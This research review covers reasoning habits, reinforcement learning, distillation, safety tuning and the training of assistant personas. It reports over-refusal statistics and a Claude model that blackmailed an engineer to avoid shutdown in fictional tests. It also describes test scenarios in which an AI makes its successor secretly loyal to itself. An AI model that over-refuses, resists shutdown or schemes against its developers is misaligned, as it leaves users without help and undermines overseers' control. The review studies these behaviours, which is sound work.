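Two models can give the same answer after working in very different ways, so researchers read the reasoning traces and count habits in them. Most counts start from four habits that *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defined using the number game Countdown. In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, for example 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32. The table adds a fifth habit, proposing alternatives, which later studies count separately. The examples in the table are invented.

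| Habit | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | checks a result | "30 + 3 is 33, which is one too many." |
| Backtracking | abandons an approach that fails | "Adding won't work, so I'll go back and multiply." |
| Setting subgoals | breaks the problem into parts | "First I'll make 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |
| Working backwards | starts from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8." |
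| Proposing alternatives | brings up another idea | "Perhaps I could start with 30 − 25." |

*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), which develops a taxonomy for telling models apart by their reasoning traces, notes that other studies use the same four habits. Studies don't always count these habits the same way. Gandhi and colleagues count checks of intermediate results as verification, whereas *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) counts only checks against the target. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts discovering a failure as verification and only the change of course as backtracking. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) searches for keywords such as "wait" and "double-check", so it would miss a check that is worded differently.

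A model may also check its work without writing the check down. Late in training, one model that Gandhi and colleagues studied stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of written checks would fall even if the model still compared every result with the target.

### Why one model improved at Countdown and another didn't

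Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores. After about 30 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and by the end of training it solved about 60% of the problems. Llama reached only 30%.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before this training began. As Qwen improved, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their pretraining data, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the improvement.

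The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular reasoning habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Fine-tuning on empty traces, or on meaningless placeholders of the same length, left its final score at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct solutions.

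When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning led Llama to check and backtrack more, but to set fewer subgoals and work backwards less.

Because examples from Countdown might teach a model only how to play Countdown, the researchers ran another experiment with mathematical web pages. They had a larger Qwen model find pages that showed the habits and pages that mostly didn't, and rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They continued Llama's pretraining separately on each set of 8.3 million tokens, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on the habit-rich text matched the smaller Qwen model, while the other improved little.

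This is good evidence that pretraining text can supply reasoning habits, because both sets had the same format, size and rewriting model. The pages may still have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problems they discussed, since people may backtrack more when they write about harder problems. Gandhi and colleagues also call the habits necessary for this kind of improvement, but results from one game and one retrained model are not enough to establish that.

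The amount of text is small, about 1/12,000 as much as Olmo 3 was trained on in midtraining. The habits were also rare in the 200,000 mathematical pages the researchers sampled. If quality filters select polished solutions over pages where someone makes a mistake and corrects it, they could make the habits rarer still, though none of these experiments tested that.

### What reinforcement learning amplifies

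Nobody outside Alibaba can trace Qwen's habits to particular documents, because the company hasn't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models. Their data included three sets of solutions, each written by a different model in its own format. GPT-3.5 wrote the programs in TinyGSM, Mixtral wrote those in OpenMathInstruct1, and Llama 3.1 wrote the prose solutions in OpenMathInstruct2. After reinforcement learning, a model pretrained on all three mostly used the format of one.

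Reinforcement learning also amplified traits that had no bearing on correctness. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one small model on TinyGSM alone. During reinforcement learning, the model copied the question into the opening comment of its programs more often, left out other comments, and came to use one style of quotation mark. These traits probably became more common because they appeared in correct programs.

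The pretraining mixture affected how well the billion-parameter models did on harder problems more than reinforcement learning did. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a model whose only pretraining set of worked problems was TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A model also pretrained on the two OpenMathInstruct sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. It did better partly because those two sets include problems that resemble the test.

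In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) argue that reinforcement learning selects the strategy that suits the training problems. They tested this with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where counting past 10 starts again at 0. They replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols so that a model couldn't rely on familiar sums.

Some problems gave a starting number and a list of steps and asked for the result. Others gave the steps and the result and asked for the starting number. Suppose the steps are "add 3, then add 1" and the result is 3. A model working backwards computes 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. A model working forwards has to write x + 3 + 1 = 3 and solve for x. The backward method is easier for problems like this one, while the forward method is easier when the problem asks for the result.

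Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on short problems with forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of the two. They then trained the copies on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of longer problems each model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Solutions in fine-tuning | Finding the result | Finding the start |
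|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

A model that had seen only one method got better at using it but didn't discover the other. The model that had seen both chose between them at random at first, but within about 40 training steps it was using the forward method to find results and the backward method to find starting numbers. The reinforcement learning reward formula predicts this split because it applies to each prompt separately, so it can favour different methods on different problems.

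When 75% or 90% of the training problems asked for the result, the forward method rose to about the same share of answers. The choice of problems caused this change, but a researcher who only counted methods might conclude that reinforcement learning favours forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may likewise become common in reasoning models because it suits the problems developers train on.

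This could also explain why Zhao and colleagues' models converged on a single format, since their training problems were all of one kind. But selection can go wrong, as it did for the model trained on eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1.

### What the starting model has to contain

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear during reinforcement learning, though they accept that longer training on hard problems may produce some. They also tested chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning improved performance on long chains only if the fine-tuning data had included short ones. Earlier researchers had found that a model could learn to combine skills during reinforcement learning after learning each skill separately.

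Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile such results. Reinforcement learning needs complete correct solutions to reward, so it matters how often the starting model produces one, as well as whether it has the separate skills. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is about 6%. If its chance on each attempt is 1 in 100,000, that falls to about 0.06%. If every attempt fails, all of them get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce.

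Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 23451 and then 53451. Three small models learned each operation separately and performed it almost perfectly. Given 150 problems that combined the operations, they solved none in 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, but the third, Google's Gemma, scored 48%. According to the logs, Gemma had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before this training, and those few successes may have been enough to start the improvement.

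After training on 100 examples of combined operations, one of the models that had stayed at zero solved 6.4% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%. With 300 examples, it solved 75.1% before reinforcement learning and 98.8% after.

The same reasoning fits Llama's failure at Countdown. A model that almost never backtracks will produce few successful answers that include backtracking, so the reward can't do much to make backtracking more common. Qu's own evidence is limited to toy problems and small models, and Qu acknowledges that it doesn't show whether measuring the separate skills improves predictions.

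### Habits inherited from a teacher

Distillation can give a student these habits directly, because the student learns to imitate whole traces. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both teachers generated traces for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's traces. All four models did better after learning from gpt-oss. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.6% on five benchmarks after learning from gpt-oss and 49.5% after learning from R1. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 50.5% and 29.5%.

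To compare the teachers' reasoning, Li and colleagues had another model label each step as proposing a new idea, continuing the current one, checking something or backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. The probability that a proposal was followed by another was 0.53 for R1 and 0.34 for gpt-oss. If these probabilities hold throughout a run of proposals, the average run is 1/(1 − 0.53), or about 2.1, proposals long for R1 and about 1.5 for gpt-oss.

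Part of this gap reflects how often each model makes proposals. If the steps came in random order, the probabilities would be about 0.33 and 0.23. Both teachers therefore cluster their proposals to a similar degree, and the main difference is that R1 makes more of them.

The students inherited the difference. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen model trained on R1's traces was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than the same base model trained on gpt-oss's traces. The students differed only in the traces they learned from, so a teacher's structure of reasoning can pass to a student. Olmo 3 Think also learned from R1's traces and may have inherited some of R1's structure too.

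It is harder to show that frequent proposals made R1's students worse. Li and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the steps in every training trace and trained new students on the rest. Deletion should hurt students more when each step depends on the one before than when many steps belong to side paths that lead nowhere. It clearly hurt the students of gpt-oss but barely affected those of R1, a few of which improved on some benchmarks. R1's traces therefore contain more steps that a student can do without. But because the deletions were random, the test doesn't show that those steps were the proposals. They could instead be repeated calculations, since R1's traces are also longer and may contain more repetition.

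To test the effect of the proposals themselves, the researchers also ranked R1's traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". An 8-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 57.4% after training on all the traces, 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps, and 56.2% after training on the half with the most. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so the benefit didn't come from shorter traces. The 2.2-point improvement is less than half of the 5.3-point gap between this student and the one trained by gpt-oss, so much of the difference between the teachers remains unexplained.

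These results can be reconciled with the Countdown experiments, in which more backtracking helped. Backtracking means abandoning an idea that has failed, which is different from proposing another one. Llama also started with very little backtracking, whereas a third of R1's steps were already proposals, and a habit that helps a model when it is rare can waste effort once it is common.

### How the first word can decide the method

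A student model trained on several kinds of traces can also learn several ways of reasoning, and the first word of a trace can affect which one it uses. DeepSeek's smaller distilled models learned from a mixture of direct solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and R1 traces that backtracked often. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues made two of these models begin their traces with different words. After "Okay" or "Alright", the models usually checked and revised their work, wrote much longer traces and solved more mathematics problems. After "To", they tended to go straight to an answer.

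The models often chose badly when left to decide how to reason. They usually went straight to an answer when asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, which is 12, and making them start with "Okay" raised accuracy on such problems by up to 60%. They tended to write long traces when asked for the capital of a country, though they did better with short ones.

Nguyen and colleagues think longer training can make a model less likely to solve a problem in at least one of many attempts because the training examples show which method the writer chose but not why. To test this, they trained models on equal numbers of prose solutions and programs. When each problem had only one kind of solution, models that trained longer used one method per problem more consistently, and their success rate over many attempts fell. When each problem had both kinds, that rate stayed nearly stable. In a separate puzzle that required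 choosing the right path through a graph, adding a short reason for each choice also prevented the decline.

The unused methods were still available. In two other small models, Nguyen and colleagues chose at random among the eight most likely first tokens. This recovered much of the lost success over repeated attempts and generally worked better than raising the temperature. Some of the narrowing in final answers after post-training may therefore start with the choice of first word.

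### Do these findings extend to explanation and argument?

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the habits are not specific to mathematics. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to finding explanations for evidence, defines backtracking as revising or abandoning an explanatory hypothesis. A model that first blames a shop's closure on online competition, then notices that the shop's sales were rising and considers the rent instead, would be backtracking.

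Imitation is the mechanism most likely to carry over to other subjects, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the structure of its examples, whatever their subject. If a teacher model's explanations propose several causes before settling on one, a student trained on them will probably learn to do the same. Habits learned from mathematics traces are less certain to appear when a model explains poverty or crime, because the Countdown and distillation experiments tested students only on numerical problems.

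The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to predict. In Countdown, it rewards backtracking because backtracking helps a model reach a number that a program can check. No program can check why a shop closed, so a judge model would have to score the answer. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that confidently name a single cause, training could discourage the model from considering others. If it gives higher scores to balanced answers, the model might learn to list several causes without weighing them.

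Even where answers can be checked, the link between habits and success can change quickly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* tracked a model on programming problems during fine-tuning. After 10 training steps, verification was more common in wrong solutions than in correct ones (3.67 versus 1.65 on the study's normalised scale). After 20 steps, it was far more common in correct ones (10.81 versus 1.88). A habit may therefore indicate good reasoning at one point in training but not at another. This change would be hard to detect in explanations, which rarely have a correct answer to check against.

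A grader that reads a model's reasoning trace could reward reasoning that only looks careful. OpenAI says it aims to keep reasoning traces out of grading during reinforcement learning, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders could see them during some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

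## What does safety tuning change besides what a model refuses?

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. A typical answer contains a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason, such as a warning that the act is illegal or dangerous.

Safety tuning can teach a model more than the developer intends. The model may learn which acts are harmful, or it may learn to apologise whenever a request contains a word like "shoot". In the second case, it will also refuse to tell a user where to shoot a good photo. Researchers call this a false refusal, or over-refusal.

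### What a model learns from each part of a refusal

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the stock refusal sentence and the reason for refusing separately. They fine-tuned base models, which had no earlier safety tuning, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The harmful requests were the same in every version, but a larger model edited the answers to keep only the stock sentence, only the reason, or both. Kim and Kim then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests and on XSTest prompts that look alarming but are safe. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a range where results differed between the two harmful sets.

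| Refusals in the training data | Safe prompts answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason only | 71 | 2–6 |
| Stock sentence only | 48 | 2–3 |
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39 | 2 |
| Stock sentence at the end | 60 | 2–4 |
| One of 15 stock sentences, then reason | 55 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 2–4 |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80 | 4–5 |
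| Reason only, without naming the act | 66 | 2–3 |

The harmful requests never changed, so the wording of the answers must have caused the differences. Even the opening "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, lowered the share of safe prompts answered from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening therefore causes much of the drop, regardless of its meaning.

This may be because a model trained on refusals that all begin with the same sentence can predict that sentence as soon as a request resembles the harmful ones. A single alarming word could be enough. A reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is different for each request, so the model has to use what the request is about to predict it. In the training data, the stock sentence is also followed only by explanations of why a request is wrong, so a model that starts with it will rarely go on to help.

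Kim and Kim found some support for this by examining which words in 79 safe prompts most affected the start of each model's answer. For the model trained on reasons alone, these words reflected the meaning of the request in 78 prompts. For the model trained on both parts, they did so in only 7, and in 48 they were alarming words.

In another test, the researchers added the stock sentence only to training answers whose requests contained a certain word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. Kim and Kim report that questions with other alarming words were largely unaffected, but their figures show that the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 42% in all four models whose stock sentence was tied to a different word. That is a drop from 30 answers to 21 on only 50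 questions, but it suggests that the habit can spread beyond the word that prompts it.

The percentages for safe prompts come from a strict judge model, which counted partial refusals, evasions and answers overloaded with ethical caveats as failures. So the 29% of safe prompts that the reason-only model failed to answer include some that it didn't refuse outright. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of human evaluators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

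Answer length doesn't explain the result either, because reasons cut to one sentence, about as long as the stock sentence, still led to far fewer false refusals. But training on reasons alone may make a model slightly less safe. Mistral-7B answered at most 1% of harmful requests after training on both parts and 4% to 6% after training on reasons alone. When Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 as the judge, the differences across four models were at most 3 percentage points and went in both directions.

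### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Assistants also decline questions they can't answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. A set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model can't know, and that of a private individual, which it shouldn't reveal. The other two questions would ask for phone numbers it can safely give, such as a library's.

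For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the model's internal activations on each answerable question from those on its refused counterpart and averaging the differences. The two directions overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models in the layer where they were most alike. The kinds separated clearly only in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude that a model commits to refusing before it specifies the grounds. They kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, so the result may not hold for borderline requests.

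Safety tuning also affected how often models declined trivia questions, as expected if the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Safety tuning alone raised the share of trivia questions that Llama-3-8B declined from 17% to 32%. Its correct answers fell from 63% to 49%, while its wrong answers stayed at about 19%. Llama declined more often without getting better at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Qwen did better, with wrong answers falling more than correct ones.

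The order of training mattered too. The table shows the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 26.4 | 35.3 | 82.8 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 59.6 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Safety refusals only | 12.4 | 20.4 | 79.6 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2 | 18.2 | 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8 | 65.8 | 84.2 |
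| Both mixed together | 16.0 | 22.4 | 35.8 |

Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training suppresses answers so broadly that later knowledge training can't make refusals selective again. But their safety data also train models to answer harmless requests that look harmful, and later training may overwrite some of this behavior. The low rates of refusing safe prompts after mixed training fit this explanation. Overwriting can't explain everything, because all three models refused more safe prompts after safety training followed by knowledge training than after knowledge training alone. The Gemma figures also need caution, since the released model apparently refused safe prompts more often than unsafe ones (82.8% versus 78%).

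### Does safety tuning make reasoning worse?

Safety tuning alone lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 65.5% to 50.3% in the same study, but raised Qwen's from 62.6% to 71.1%. Researchers call such a loss of reasoning ability the *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before safety tuning and θ for those afterwards. A negative Δ means that the model has paid a tax.

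In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large losses in reasoning accuracy when they safety-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to write reasoning traces. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every answer was a fixed, short reasoning trace followed by an immediate refusal. Training on it cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying Qwen model scored before it learned to write reasoning traces. With SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning traces, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers remained harmful.

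A year later, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that much of the loss came from how the training answers were written. They had a 7-billion-parameter model reword the DirectRefusal traces and answers before training on them. Average accuracy fell from 57.8% before safety tuning to 18.5% after training on the original wording, but only to 48.7% after training on the model's own wording. The safety score was 99.5% with the original wording and 96.3% with the model's.

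Xie and colleagues blame the mismatch between the original text and what the model would normally write. But the rewording also replaced a fixed short trace with varied ones, which could matter just as much. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which has a model generate its own safety examples, also cautions that the size of the mismatch alone doesn't determine later performance.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing or unusable answers rather than worse reasoning. After training on another safety dataset, the model that Xie and colleagues tested scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. A model that reasoned badly but still chose an option should score higher than 4.3%. This model may have given answers in the wrong format or reached the 5,000-token limit before answering.

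Changing the training method can also prevent most of the loss in reasoning ability from safety tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal with low-rank adaptation. Even at rank 1, the most restrictive setting, the models became about as safe as after full fine-tuning and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing takes a simple change to the parameters, and that full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary ones. The method didn't work as well on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

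*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning to make a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model safer, and the model also did slightly better on the AIME mathematics competition. The paper also reports that this training reduced exploratory reasoning about harmful requests while preserving reflection on legitimate tasks. Most studies of the safety tax measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether a model checks its work or backtracks less often.

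These results show that the safety tax depends heavily on the data and the method, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss. The largest losses come from an unusual setup in which the final round of training uses only safety examples. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) notes that developers usually mix safety examples with general instructions to preserve other abilities. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include both.

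### Does reasoning training weaken safety?

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. Before Huang and colleagues applied any safety tuning, they compared Qwen-32B-Instruct with three reasoning models built on it. The original gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 29.5% and 60.4%. The training examples for such models are mostly mathematics and science problems, so a model may lose its earlier tendency to refuse.

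A model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests when it writes a reasoning trace, even though its parameters stay the same. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, whose users can turn the trace on or off. With the trace on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 31.7% to 40.8% in the next smallest. In the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, it rose by only 1.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Some traces contained harmful material even though the final answer was a refusal, so counting only unsafe final answers misses some of the harmful output.

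Latif and colleagues also compared the two main versions of Olmo 3, Instruct and Think, both of which had safety training. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0%, the final Instruct model to 3.9% and the final Think model to 7.6%. The gap between Instruct and Think doesn't isolate the effect of learning to reason, because their other training data also differed.

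### Training a model to reason over written rules

Developers can also train models to reason about safety. Guan and colleagues (2024) introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over written safety rules before it answers. Latif and colleagues cite it as a case in which more reasoning made a model safer. Safety therefore depends on what a model learns to reason about, as well as whether it writes out its reasoning.

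STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 examples, applies a similar idea through supervised fine-tuning. Its traces compare each request with written policies. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, training on STAR-1 raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 98.4% but lowered reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 40.7%, a much smaller loss than with DirectRefusal. Accuracy fell further, to 21.1%, after training on a third dataset, R1-ACT, which also teaches a model to assess whether a request is harmful. Training a model to reason about harm is therefore not enough to preserve its other reasoning. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute STAR-1's better result to its written policies.

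STAR-1 also works better for some models than for others. Jia and colleagues found that it raised the safety score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score of IBM's Granite by only 0.02. Granite was already safer, so it had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 also generated the STAR-1 traces, which may have made them easier for the distilled model to learn from. None of these tests shows whether a model trained to consult rules can extend them to cases they don't cover, which is one argument for teaching the principles behind the rules.

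### Caveats, moral commentary and both sides

People often blame safety tuning when an assistant adds unnecessary caveats, lectures the user or presents both sides of a question that has a clear answer. The experiments on the safety tax provide little evidence about these habits, because they measured harmful answers and benchmark accuracy. Kim and Kim's strict judge did penalise excessive ethical caveats, but it combined them with refusals and evasions in a single figure.

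Their sample answers illustrate the habit. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both the stock refusal sentence and the reasons declined and advised caution with balloons. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. But when asked how to blow up a house, the reason-only model warned about the law and harm to people. Leaving out the stock sentence may therefore reduce moral commentary on harmless requests, but the refusal of a harmful one is still mostly moral commentary. These are single examples, so they can't show how often either model moralises.

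Users' complaints are also anecdotal, as are many complaints about verbal tics. Even a careful count of caveats in finished assistants wouldn't show that safety tuning caused them, because ordinary preference tuning or the developer's hidden instructions could also lead a model to present both sides, particularly on political questions.

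## Does training on reasons and principles change how a model decides and explains?

Examples of good behaviour rarely show why the behaviour is good. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant declines to help landlords hide a leak from new tenants. An assistant that cares only about the law would decline, and so would one that cares about the tenants, but the two would act differently if hiding the leak were legal. These examples don't determine which motive the model learns, and developers can't write an example for every case.

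Some developers therefore add text that explains the motive. They may put the reasons into the fine-tuning answers, or train the model beforehand on documents about how the assistant thinks. Bayes' rule shows why the earlier documents could matter. For two motives A and B,

odds of A after the examples = odds of A before × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B).

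If both motives would produce the same examples, the fraction is 1 and the examples don't change the earlier odds. If the documents had made A three times as likely as B, A would remain three times as likely. If some of the examples fit only B, they can quickly outweigh the documents. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, and its results may differ, but the formula gives a prediction to test.

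### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this reasoning to whole characters. They work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and credit earlier writers with the main idea. A base model has to predict what many real people, fictional people and fictional AIs would write, so it learns to imitate them. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer.

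This would explain why a model trained to slip security flaws into ordinary code also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious in general. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the same answers no longer had this effect, because following such a request is not a sign of malice. Documents alone can also give a character a trait. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data included no examples of such answers.

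Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model only simulates characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has its own goals and plays the Assistant to pursue them. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps users engaged, even if no character has that aim.

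One experiment shows that post-training also affects what a model writes in the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who is about to flip a coin to choose between a probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. It wrote the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

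The persona selection model is also hard to disprove. Marks and colleagues suggest that when an assistant makes a mistake no person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the language model is playing its character badly. A single Assistant character could explain why ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond its Nerdy personality, but so could the parameters that all of its personalities share.

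### Adding and removing text about AI

If the Assistant resembles the AIs in its pretraining text, stories about hostile machines could make it behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a block list to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

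Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without matching documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
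| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

The researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents from each question in the first set, so the 9% could partly reflect practice on the test. The 6% is better evidence because no documents matched the questions in the second set. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Random guessing would pick the harmful action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the extra bad examples made no difference on the second set.

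The researchers then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference tuning. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the one with extra good examples. Even the model with extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

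Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to get the benefit. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the harmful action in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% when they added such examples throughout. The good examples lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers trained each model only once and used no reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how far these results apply to current assistants.

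### From a document about cream cheese to a value

Developers can also use midtraining documents to try to change what a model learns from later examples. Chloe Li and colleagues introduced a method for this, Model Spec Midtraining, in May 2026. A model spec is a document that states how a model should behave and why. In a toy example, one model trains on documents that link an assistant's liking for cream cheese to affordability, and another on documents that link it to American values. Both models then go through the same fine-tuning on answers that favour cream cheese. If the documents determine what the models learn from these answers, the first should come to favour affordable things in general, and the second American things. They should then give different answers when asked to choose between, for example, an American car and a cheaper import.

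The second model might favour the American car simply because it had read documents that praised America. To isolate the effect on how the model interprets the fine-tuning, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated

(T_both − T_examples) − (T_documents − T_neither),

where T is the strength of the value after training on both the documents and the cream cheese examples, on one of them, or on neither. If the documents raised support for American values by 10 points without the examples and by 26 points with them, the result would be 16 points.

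They approximately repeated the experiment with six models and both values. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral's Nemo had the largest effect for affordability and Llama had the largest for American values, but neither showed an effect for the other value. The documents can change what a model learns from the same examples, but not reliably.

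### Teaching reasons to Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that Anthropic ran after finding a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, an assistant with access to tools can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples.

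| Additional training data | Tokens | Unethical actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3 |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The assistant behaved well in every training example about similar dilemmas. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers told the model that wrote them to think carefully about its role and oppose deception, then removed this instruction before training. "Reasoning" means the explanation in the answer, since the examples had no separate reasoning trace. The instruction may also have changed other things about the answers, so Kim and Kim's edits to refusals, which kept or removed only the reason, are a cleaner test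 of what reasons contribute.

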